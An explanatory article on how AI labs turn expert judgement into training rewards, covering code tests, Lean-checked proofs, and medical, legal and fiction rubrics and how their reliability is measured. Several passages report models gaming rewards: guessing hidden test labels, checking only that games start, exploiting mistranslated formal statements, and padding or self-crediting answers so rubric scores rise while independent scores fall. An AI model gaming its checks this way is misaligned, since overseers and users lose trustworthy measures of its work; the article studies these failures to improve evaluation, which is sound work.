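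Worse, training on many automatically collected tasks with unstated names may favour models that guess what a test will look for and neglect whatever it won't measure. For example, an issue might ask for an extra field on an application form, while the test finds the field by an internal label that users never see and the issue doesn't mention. Erdil reports seeing models reason explicitly about which label a hidden test might use. That is consistent with the explanation, but Mechanize has a commercial interest in it because it sells better-made tasks, and it has to infer the cause from how the models behave.

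Even when a grader can compare software with a perfect reference, somebody who knows how people use the software has to decide which parts of its behavior the grader should check. Mechanize gave models 24 hours to write an emulator, a program that imitates another machine, for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The console is deterministic, so the same game and button presses always produce the same pictures, and the models could compare their work with a flawless emulator at any time. Most only checked that games started. Some pressed a button to get past the opening menu, but none played a game. The finished emulators typically started games well but failed once play began. A grader that checked only the opening screens would have scored them highly.

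Experts can write broader tests, based on what users do and how similar software has failed. Other qualities of software are hard to test at all. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests while some make better design decisions, such as how to divide a program so that the next engineer can change it safely. DeepSeek's engineers supplied human-written rubrics for their internal coding tasks, even though the tasks came with the original code and a working environment. So some expert work in software already consists of writing rubrics, which medicine and law also require.

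Mechanize also considers the old supply of tasks close to exhausted. Erdil says that collecting published code with its tests worked a year earlier, when models struggled to follow simple instructions, but no longer does. *SWE-rebench V2* gives some reason to doubt this. The best of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.5, solved only 25% of the sampled tasks on a single attempt. Faulty tasks do not explain all the failures, since it solved only 22% of a sample labelled clean. But newer models have appeared since then, and tasks built from published bug fixes do not test whether a model can plan a large program or anticipate its users' needs.

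### Mathematics after AI proofs

Mathematics seldom needs an environment, and for years problem writers made answers easy to mark by restricting their form. Surge AI told writers of school-level word problems to make every answer a single whole number and put any units in the question. Recruiters now look for more advanced writers. A Mercor advertisement offers mathematicians up to $60 an hour to write original questions with worked solutions.

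Questions that models cannot already answer are becoming hard to write. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, trains models for Surge AI. According to the Swedish business report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS), he writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, enters them into the latest ChatGPT, and sees the answer within half an hour. This is one mathematician's experience, and the report does not give the number of problems that ChatGPT failed to solve.

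Another mathematician, Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, had a similar surprise with a problem he contributed to FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems for testing models. He had developed the problem over about 20 years, and its solution ran to 13 pages. NDTV's *"Deeply Impressed"* reports that in March 2026 GPT-5.4 solved it once in 11 attempts. By the standards of Barber and Denain's interviewees, a 9% pass rate is suitable for training. But when models can solve such a problem easily, few mathematicians have another that they have spent 20 years developing.

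By then models were also solving open problems. An internal OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and then several hundred other open problems, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Labs no longer need an expert who knows the answer to a training question, provided that a proof checker such as Lean can verify the model's solution.

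Such checking is now widely available. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* quotes a report on Neel Somani, a software engineer who gave ChatGPT a problem and got a full solution 15 minutes later. He evaluated the proof and used a tool called Harmonic to put it into a form a computer could check, and it held up. Proofs in ordinary language still need human readers. Johnson (2026), in The Washington Post, describes 30 mathematicians meeting at Harvard University in June to grade AI answers to ten problems for a project called First Proof. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems gave a passing answer. A training run that needed millions of such grades could not get them from meetings of mathematicians.

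Grechuk has complained of wrong solutions that look convincing and waste the reader's time, according to a summary of a Surge AI interview in Plushcap's *The Human/AI Frontier*. A proof checker such as Lean rejects those, but it doesn't check whether the problem was translated correctly into a formal statement. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator forgets "greater than 2", the formal statement becomes false, because no two primes add up to 2. A model could refute that statement in one line, and Lean would accept the refutation. The model would then be rewarded without having resolved the actual conjecture.

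Other errors are harder to see. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula that looks right can mean something its author did not intend. A mathematician can catch many of these errors by trying the formal statement on small cases, looking up every definition it uses, and checking whether it has an absurdly short proof. A model can do much of this too. But the statement must ultimately match what the person who posed the problem meant, and Lean cannot check that. Checking a statement takes far less time than reading a long proof.

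People also still guide some of the research. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who now works at OpenAI, solved a 42-year-old problem in optimisation theory with ChatGPT in 12 hours, after more than 40 hours without it had led nowhere. He caught the model's errors and steered it towards promising ideas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. A proof checker can take over catching errors. Steering the model depends on judging which unfinished ideas are worth pursuing, and a model that tries thousands of ideas at once needs less of that judgment.

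Judging what is interesting is the least checkable part of mathematics. A computer can produce endless true statements, but nearly all of them are dull, and nothing in Lean distinguishes a theorem that opens up a field from one that nobody will use. John Urschel, a mathematician at MIT, told Abazorius in *Why Building Math Muscles Remains Important in the AI Era* that the true value of a machine's proof comes from a person understanding it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, is less sure that people will keep a place in mathematics. In Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, he declines to say whether it is all over for human mathematicians.

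Neither was talking about jobs making training data. To train a model to pose good questions, a lab would need mathematicians to judge which questions were good, and those judgements would be as open to dispute as opinions about a short story. There is little sign so far that labs are buying such judgements on a large scale. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought mathematics might be shrinking as a field for training tasks, and another found that mathematics tasks were easy to make but improved a model's wider abilities less than other tasks did.

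## Turning expert judgement into a reward in medicine, law and writing

In medicine and law, labs buy disputable expert judgements on a large scale, usually as rubrics that a model grader applies to attempts the expert will never read. Labs keep their training rubrics private, but several companies have published test sets made in much the same way, which show what the work involves.

### How experts write a rubric

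The work begins with a prompt that someone might really send. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built *PRBench*, a test set from Scale AI, by asking 182 legal and financial professionals for questions that they or their clients would care about. They discouraged questions that read like an exam. In about 30% of the tasks, the expert first had a conversation of up to ten turns with a model, so that the final question depended on the earlier turns. The researchers also encouraged experts to hint at the relevant country or state. Without that hint, two lawyers could write different rubrics and both be right.

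Next, the expert has to work out what a good answer contains, and one way is to write one. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, had clinicians draft an ideal answer to each of five difficult cases and built the criteria from those answers. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, started from existing answers. Their clinicians read three to five AI-written notes on the same consultation, picked the best and the worst, and wrote criteria to tell them apart. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score in three rounds of grading was above the worst note's highest. Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed. Working from real answers reminds an expert of mistakes that are easy to overlook, but the rubric may leave out mistakes that none of those answers contain.

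Each criterion should test one thing and include whatever the grader needs to know. "States that the claim must be filed within two years" is better than "Gives the correct deadline", which requires the grader to know the law. Akyürek and colleagues also required criteria that most readers would agree on, and forbade overlaps so that a response would not lose points twice for the same mistake.

The expert then gives each criterion a weight. In *PRBench*, experts first chose one of six descriptions, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number in the matching range. A critical requirement was worth 8 to 10 points and an optional extra 1 to 3. Penalties had the same ranges with a minus sign and covered things a response should not contain, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Experts may find it hard to rate any criterion as minor.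 Of the 184 criteria that Ismail and colleagues collected, 108 had the highest weight, and when most criteria are critical, the weights do little to show which matter most.

A second expert reviews and edits the rubric. After this review, independent experts judged 93.9% of the criteria in *PRBench* to be sound. But reading a rubric is a weaker test than doing the task. For *APEX-Agents*, a test set from Mercor, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had experts who had not seen the tasks carry out 96 of the 480 from scratch. In 10% of those, the experts found a minor fault in the prompt, the rubric or the accompanying details.

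Finally, a model grader marks each criterion as met or not met. The formula for the score is like the one that Gunjal and colleagues use, except that penalties count as negative points:

score = points for all criteria met, including penalties ÷ total of the positive points

A result below 0 counts as 0, and no result can exceed 1.

Suppose the prompt is "My father is 74 and takes warfarin. He hit his head this morning and now has a headache. Can he take ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows clotting, so even a minor blow to the head can cause dangerous bleeding. The table shows two answers marked against an invented rubric with four requirements and one penalty.

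| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that he needs emergency care now | +10 | Not met | Met |
| Advises against ibuprofen because it adds to the risk of bleeding | +7 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs of bleeding in the brain, such as confusion or repeated vomiting | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Advises telling the hospital about the warfarin | +3 | Not met | Not met |
| Suggests aspirin instead | −8 | Met | Not met |

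The positive points add up to 25. Answer A earns 7 + 5 − 8 = 4 points, for a score of 0.16, and answer B earns 17 points, for 0.68. Answer A sounds careful and would have scored 0.48 without the penalty, but aspirin also increases the risk of bleeding.

The expert could instead have written the last criterion to give 8 points for not suggesting aspirin. The maximum would then be 33 points, and the scores would rise to 0.36 and 0.76. Even "I can't help with that" would earn 0.24. On a published test, this change would make every model look better. It would make no difference in training with the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1*, which subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Those two steps undo the change because the rewording shifts and rescales all the scores in the same way.

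Raising negative scores to zero affects training. An answer that recommended both ibuprofen and aspirin would earn −8 points, or −0.32. If that becomes 0, the answer ties with "I can't help with that", and training no longer favours the harmless reply over the dangerous one. *PRBench* lets single answers score below zero and applies the zero minimum only to the average over all prompts. A lab that uses such a rubric for training has good reason to keep negative scores for individual answers.

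### HealthBench and its successor

The best-known public example of this work is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). The 262 physicians who worked on it had practised in 60 countries. For each of its 5,000 conversations, physicians wrote a rubric for the reply to the user's last message. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, or about ten for each conversation. The user may be a patient or a health worker, and the languages vary. Some of the conversations were synthetic and others came from people trying to make models fail (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*).

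Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria and accuracy for 33%, according to Inspect Evals' independent version of the test. Another 16% concern awareness of context, such as asking for missing information, and the rest cover communication and following instructions. A smaller version of the test uses only 34 criteria that several physicians validated. This is a sensible precaution, because *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians often disagree, mostly for reasons specific to the case.

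Physicians who wrote their own replies without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60. Part of the gap is probably due to the benchmark's emphasis on completeness. A doctor will make the main point and stop, while a model can easily write a page that covers a dozen criteria. A model trained to maximize this score would learn to write long replies whether or not patients wanted them.

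But length may not explain the models' whole lead on HealthBench. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared complete responses without relying on a rubric total. They rated those of a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above replies that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but the result suggests that the lead is not just an effect of the scoring.

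A successor, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. It tests clinicians' own work in consultations, documentation and research. Doctors wrote the conversations, and about a third came from deliberate attempts to find the models' weaknesses. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Physicians' own responses scored 43.7 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT built for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

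Besides working on the test sets, the physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for OpenAI by June 2026, and OpenAI turns their feedback into new rubrics. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, so if they did all the reviewing, they read an average of about 2,700 responses each. OpenAI describes the rubrics as a way to measure its models and does not say how much it also trains on them.

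Separate criteria are useful mainly because they reveal omissions. Ismail and colleagues gave their five cases to GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models met every criterion for style, but none met more than 42% of those for clinical reasoning. One case was a patient with a ruptured aorta, the body's main artery, at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. The clinicians' answer was to transfer the patient but state clearly that nobody should attempt resuscitation if the heart stopped on the way. None of the models' plans included that instruction, and a reader comparing three fluent plans could easily miss that it wasn't there. The researchers kept only cases on which the models averaged below 0.60, so the low scores are weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary medical questions.

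### Using rubrics as rewards

A rubric that works as a test may not work as a reward, since a model in training has thousands of chances to exploit it. Gunjal and colleagues tried using rubrics as rewards in medicine and science, without paying experts to write them. They took about 20,000 medical questions from existing collections and had GPT-4o turn each reference answer into a list of criteria, usually seven or eight.

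One question asked how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood during the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommended starting with about 150 because rapid correction can be harmful. The rubric gave the highest weights to the formula and the figure of 150, and a slightly lower one to explaining why the first dose should be partial. The medical judgement came from whoever wrote the reference answer, so a physician who recommended starting with 200 units would lose points.

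The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model using GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the group-comparison procedure in *DeepSeek-R1*. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and GPT-4o mini graded them. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies with simpler rewards, in which the grader scored each answer out of ten without any criteria, either with or without the reference answer.

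The clearest comparison used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and another 1,000 for testing. The table gives the scores.

| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did about as well as the model's, at 34.8%. The model-written rubric beat the plain mark out of ten by 12 points. Nearly 8 of those points came from showing the grader a reference answer, and only about 4 came from breaking that answer into criteria.

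GPT-4o mini also graded the final test, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce answers that this grader scores highly. A multiple-choice science test avoids this problem, and on that test rubrics raised scores by up to 7% relative to the plain mark out of ten. Gunjal and colleagues report a larger gain, 31%, on HealthBench from their larger medical training set, but the science result is better evidence that the model had learned something more general.

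Experts may not need to weight rubric criteria so carefully. The best results came from showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark, so that the grader did the weighing. In a separate comparison, the rubric scored 38.8% without importance labels and 37.2% with them. Removing the pitfalls, the criteria that penalise mistakes, made no difference, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls didn't help because a model wrote them, and wrote them poorly, since predicting a dangerous mistake takes experience. If they are right, experts should spend their time writing pitfalls rather than deciding whether a criterion deserves six points or seven.

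A single list of general criteria for every question, such as "the response is concise", did worse than a separate rubric for each question, which means a lab has to pay for a new rubric with each prompt. But one general rubric can be enough if the task is narrow. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent trained for the investment company Vanguard. The agent rewrites a user's question before a search engine looks for relevant documents.

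Experts graded about 100 of these rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into a rubric of four weighted criteria: the rewrite should keep what the user wanted to know, keep names and numbers, be specific, and be well formed. They then checked the model grader's scores against held-out expert grades. The final reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of how high the answer appeared in the search results.

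The training set had 79,000 questions with eight attempts each, so 100 expert judgements helped to score about 630,000 attempts. The combined reward differed between attempts in 44% of the groups of eight. A hit-or-miss reward did so in only 6.5%, and the model could learn nothing from the rest. Training on the combined reward instead of the hit-or-miss reward improved the agent's success at finding the answer in the first three results by up to 6%.

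This does not yet show that the method works where nobody knows the answer. Bansal and colleagues trained and tested the agent on Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers, and the automatic part of the reward relied on those answers. That part also gave partial credit, so the experts' four criteria may account for only some of the improvement. The approach also depends on every rewrite having the same purpose, whereas two clients who ask a lawyer for advice may need different things.

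### What legal rubrics catch and miss

The legal half of *PRBench* has 500 tasks and 9,092 criteria, and all its contributors held law degrees. A typical rubric has 17 criteria. Some cover the law and its application to the client's facts. Others cover procedure, such as deadlines and required documents, or whether the response states what is uncertain and warns the client about risks.

Suppose a tenant whose heating has failed asks whether she can stop paying rent. A rubric can require the response to name the right statute, tell her to notify the landlord in writing first, and warn her that withholding rent could lead to eviction. She might be impressed by a confident response that leaves out the written notice, but following it could lose her the case. Akyürek and colleagues found that models were better at following instructions and giving practical suggestions than at getting the law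 right, and that they often reached a correct conclusion through incomplete reasoning. On the harder half of the legal tasks, the best model in late 2025 scored 0.37.

Invented court cases are difficult to catch with a rubric. *Feeding the machine* notes that models that pass bar exams still make up case law. An expert cannot list every case that doesn't exist. A general penalty for false citations would require the grader to look each one up, but a criterion is supposed to contain everything the grader needs. A separate program that searches for each citation in a legal database would be a better check.

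Rubrics also tend to leave out the questions on which good lawyers disagree. For example, *PRBench* covers the decision of whether to take a dispute to court or to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides it. Most readers could agree on whether a response compares the costs of the two, so that is a good criterion. They might not agree that arbitration is right, so a criterion that required it would break the rule on objectivity. The resulting rubric rewards a thorough comparison even if it ends in bad advice.

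A sample financial rubric from the same collection has a similar weakness. It gives 10 points for naming at least three numerical warning signs that a bank is running short of cash. A grader can count the warning signs but needs a banker's expertise to judge whether the thresholds are sensible.

Fixed weights also work poorly when two aims conflict. A contract clause that better protects the buyer may make the seller less likely to sign, and the right balance depends on how badly each side needs the deal. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, told The Verge that reinforcement learning "wants one reward function" and copes badly with conflicting values. An expert could set different weights for each negotiation, but each prompt would then need even more expert work.

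*APEX-Agents* addresses these problems with narrower questions. Teams of lawyers, bankers and consultants spent five to ten days acting out a project, with emails, spreadsheets and reports, and then wrote tasks that a model could solve only by using those files. The 160 legal tasks have an average of 4.57 criteria, and a model passes a task only if it meets all of them. The experts estimated that a lawyer would need an average of 2.4 hours per task.

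Short lists of essentials are easier to grade, but they favour questions with definite answers. Only 20 of the 160 legal tasks require the model to create or edit a file. The others require a message, such as a conclusion drawn from the documents. These test a model's ability to find and apply the right facts far more than its ability to draft a contract that both sides would accept.

Mercor has also used this format to advertise its data. In *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026), the company describes supplying 874 expert-made tasks to Applied Compute, which used them to train GLM 4.6, an open-weight model. None of these tasks appeared in the test, *APEX-Agents*. The model passed 3.8% of the test's tasks on a single attempt before training and nearly twice as many afterwards. Its pass rate on the corporate law tasks tripled.

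In one legal example, the model had to decide whether a company's payments to its shareholders complied with US tax law. Before training, it accepted the documents at face value and wrote a professional-looking memo saying the company substantially complied. After training, it read the relevant sections of the tax code, ran calculations on the payments, and found that one shareholder had received too much in two separate years.

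This is the seller's own result, and a model that nearly doubles a pass rate of 3.8% still fails more than 92% of the tasks. Mercor made both the training tasks and the test, so the model may have learned how Mercor writes tasks as well as how to practise law. Mercor also did not compare its tasks with cheaper ones, so a buyer can't tell whether automatically produced tasks could have achieved the same. At the prices that Barber and Denain collected, 874 tasks would cost between about $175,000 and $1.7 million. The tax example depends largely on arithmetic and careful reading, so we can learn little from it about the kinds of legal judgement that are hardest to grade.

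### Why stories still need readers

Suppose a prompt asks for an 800-word story about two sisters clearing out their late mother's house, in which nobody mentions the funeral. A grader can check all of those requirements. To capture quality, an editor might add that the sisters should quarrel over something small that stands for something larger. A model grader could probably recognise that too, but the criterion dictates part of the plot, so a better story in which the sisters never quarrel would lose marks.

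More general criteria do not solve the problem. A criterion such as "The dialogue is convincing" leaves the whole judgement to the grader, and readers will disagree about it. "The story contains at least three sensory details" is easy to check, but after thousands of attempts a model rewarded for it will put three sensory details into everything it writes.

The scoring formula is also a poor fit for fiction, because it adds up points as if each feature had the same value in every story. A joke may improve one funeral scene and ruin another. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that fixed rubrics are poor at approximating complex rewards, and a story's effect on its reader is surely such a reward. Originality is even harder to score, because a grader that reads one story at a time cannot detect that the model has used the same ending in the previous five hundred.

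An editor can give a preference label by choosing the better of two stories, without explaining why. The label can reflect rhythm, surprise and anything else the editor noticed, including qualities the editor could not have described beforehand. But it records only one person's taste, and a reward model trained on such labels can learn to favour length or ornament instead. Demonstrations, which are stories written for the model to imitate, need no scoring, but each one takes a writer's time, and the model learns to resemble them rather than improve on them.

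Imitation did worst in the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, but that result may not carry over to fiction. HealthBench rewards an answer for covering many points, which isn't how people judge a short story. The physicians' own replies also scored badly on HealthBench.

Labs have kept buying the older kinds of data. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, told The Verge that demand for them was still growing and that the newer kinds were almost complementary. Some assignments combine all of them. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a worker called Katya who spent several hours on each task, writing prompts for a chatbot, an ideal response to each, and then the criteria for grading other responses.

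Data companies recruit creative professionals for this work. Surge AI advertises platinum recording artists among its experts, according to a Verge article quoted by beSpacific. The television writer behind *I Work in Hollywood* applied after reading an online comment that Mercor was paying writers $150 an hour. The writer spent 20 unpaid hours on tests before getting a first contract in September 2025. These accounts show that labs want people who write well, but not how much of the work is fiction or how it divides between demonstrations, preference labels and rubrics.

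### How many hours a rubric takes

Rubric writers told The Verge that they spent ten hours or more on a single rubric, which might have more than a dozen criteria. By contrast, the 20 clinicians in Shah and colleagues' study spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric.

The two figures describe different work. The clinicians' rubrics had a median of five criteria, two of which covered topics required in every rubric, and the clinicians could start from a draft. More importantly, they had a transcript of the consultation and were judging whether a note recorded it accurately, so they did not have to invent a patient or decide on the best treatment. Even so, they found some things hard to turn into criteria, including the patient's emotions. The ten-hour figure is what some workers considered normal for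 demanding projects, and nobody has published an average across the industry.

The time each rubric takes matters a great deal when a lab orders tens or hundreds of thousands of them for one training run. HealthBench, with 5,000 conversations, would be a small order. At $100 an hour, 100,000 rubrics would cost about $3 million if each took as long as those of Shah and colleagues. If each took ten hours, they would cost $100 million and take 500 people a year of full-time work.

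Rubrics that take ten hours each to write may not save expert time. Suppose a physician can read and mark one attempt in five minutes. In ten hours, the physician could mark 120 attempts, so the rubric saves time only if the lab uses it for more than 120. A rubric that takes 17.7 minutes saves time from the fourth attempt. If a training run makes 16 attempts at each prompt and goes through the prompts once or twice, the lab has to use a ten-hour rubric in at least four runs, or to test many versions of a model, before it saves the physician any time.

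## Testing whether an expert-written reward can be trusted

A rubric saves expert time only if a lab reuses it heavily, but each scored answer gives the model another chance to find a flaw in the rubric. The lab therefore needs to know how closely the rubric's scores track answer quality.

The question about warfarin illustrates three ways the scores can go wrong. The reward is noisy if physicians disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. One might accept "go to hospital if the headache gets worse" as advice to seek emergency care now, and another might not. The rubric also has a gap in coverage. It has no criterion about driving, so an answer that tells the father to drive himself to hospital loses no points. The third problem is reward hacking. A model in training might begin every answer with "This reply lists all the signs of bleeding" because the grader gives credit for the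 claim. Models can exploit gaps in a rubric too, so the last two problems overlap, but a better rubric fixes the gaps, while a grader that credits such claims has to be improved itself.

| Weakness | How to measure it | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Several experts apply the same criteria to the same answers, and some repeat the job weeks later | They agree little more often than chance would produce |
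| Poor coverage | Experts choose the better of two answers without seeing the rubric | The rubric often gives the other answer a higher score |
| Reward hacking | People or a stronger grader, with no part in training, mark answers throughout the run | The reward keeps rising while the independent score stalls or falls |

### When experts disagree

The largest public study of noise in this kind of work is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, from February 2026. It covers 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They chose "met" 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians disagreed almost two-thirds as often as they would have by chance.

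The researchers used a statistical model to find out why some verdicts were "met" and others "not met". Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation, and differences between criteria, some of which are harder to meet, accounted for 15.8%. The model did not explain the remaining 81.8%.

The 81.8% remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in whether responses meet a criterion, because the statistical model has no term for the case itself. The study's other figures allow a rough estimate of each. With two physicians per case, the variance due to disagreement is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60% of all the variation, and real differences between responses a little over 20%.

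Very little predicted which cases physicians would disagree on. Medical specialty and response length did not, and the choice of criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. For example, whether a reply to "Is this dose safe for my son?" is adequate may depend on the boy's weight, and two physicians can assume different weights. Disagreement was almost as low, at 13.4%, where the medical evidence itself was unsettled, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good reply admits this. These categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation.

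The study's main limitation is that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. A split between two people doesn't show whether nearly all physicians would side with one of them or whether the profession is evenly divided. No physician graded the same case twice, so a careless slip looks the same as a settled difference of opinion. Slips could be common, since the study cites research in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

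The value of buying more labels for each case depends on why physicians disagree. Suppose every physician is right 87% of the time and their errors are independent. Two of them would then disagree in about 23% of cases, close to the rate in HealthBench. A majority of three would be right 95% of the time and a majority of five 98%, so extra labels would be worth buying. If the disagreements are settled differences of opinion, extra labels would only measure how opinion is split. A lab could find out fairly cheaply by showing a few hundred cases to the same physicians twice, and it could add missing details to its prompts in the meantime.

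Labels for new cases can still be worth buying. Random errors often do little harm in training, so a model may learn more from one imperfect verdict on each of 1,000 new cases than from five verdicts on each of 200.

### Whether the grader marks as an expert would

A model grader is useful only if it reproduces the experts' verdicts, but simple agreement with them can make a poor grader look good. If an expert says that 90 of 100 criteria are met, a grader that answers "met" every time agrees with the expert 90% of the time. Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring each verdict separately:

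F1 = 2 × times both gave the verdict ÷ (times the grader gave it + times the expert gave it)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The grader that always answers "met" gets 0.95 for the first and 0 for the second, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to test whether physicians' marks can improve a grader. Its test set has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two separate groups of physicians marked 11 models' answers to 250 of the cases, making 82,500 decisions per group. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 52,209 marks that physicians had given to other models' answers, and compared its marks with those of both groups.

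| Grader | Macro-F1 against group 1 | Macro-F1 against group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The two groups of physicians agreed with each other less (0.772 on average) than the trained grader agreed with either group. This doesn't show that the grader judges better than a physician, because a model that learns the typical verdict avoids the individual slips that make two people disagree. The test was also easier than a lab's usual problem, because the grader seems to have trained on the same cases and criteria, although the answers were new. Still, the result suggests that a lab can use some of its physicians' time to improve the grader as well as to write rubrics.

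Changing the grader's task can also help. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced general principles for judging personal health advice with a tree of yes-or-no criteria, and agreement with a panel of six experts rose from 0.431 to 0.787, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Better instructions alone may achieve less. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), repeatedly rewriting a leading model's prompt did not close the gap between its verdicts and the experts' consensus.

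Experts agree less when they judge a whole piece of work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a test set from OpenAI, collected tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts to compare models' work with a professional's, without labels to show which was which. A verdict counted as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The formula for agreement was:

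agreement = average of (1 − difference between the two verdicts)

Two human experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the automatic grader's margin over chance was about a quarter smaller than the experts'.

Both figures were lower for more capable models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. Noise may therefore grow as models improve, even if the experts are just as careful. The automatic grader, which used GPT-5, was also less reliable on the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own responses. That is a reason to choose a grader from a different family from the model being trained.

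### What the rubric leaves out

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward the worse answer if the rubric omits what makes that answer worse. Gunjal and colleagues tested for this with pairs of responses that people had already compared. They counted how often the preferred response got the higher score, so a useless rubric would be right half the time. Rubrics made graders of every size more accurate, and the small ones improved most.

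Another useful check is to grade an expert's own answer against the rubric. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians' answers met only 34% of the criteria, while the models' answers met 40% to 52%. The models scored higher even though GPT-5.1 graded them more strictly than physicians graded their colleagues. Either the physicians left out things patients need, or the rubrics require more than a good physician would say. A lab should find out which before it rewards a model for meeting all 30 criteria.

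A rubric can pass both checks and still fail on the unusual answers that a model writes after long training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts. Their grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria, so few of its verdicts were mistaken. Using the rubric, the panel rated the model's answers from after training higher than those from before on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it rated the answers from before training higher on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

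The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% rewarded accuracy or leaving something out. Listing ten facts an answer should contain is easy, but nobody can list every way it might mislead. HealthBench's physicians also put 76.1% of the weight on things to include, though experts might still have done better than the model that generated these rubrics.

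One remedy is to keep adding criteria as new faults appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compared pairs of responses during training and turned the differences into extra criteria. This did better than human-written rubrics alone, even on tests that used only human-written criteria. A lab that does this has to budget for updating the rubric, since one that was adequate at the start may miss faults that appear partway through training.

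### How models exploit a rubric

Reward hacking affects rubrics as well as code tests. The warning sign is a gap between the reward and an independent score that widens during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade answers to difficult HealthBench questions.

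The scores from both graders rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. If Claude were only a stricter grader, its scores would be lower throughout, but they would not start to fall while GPT-4o mini's rose.

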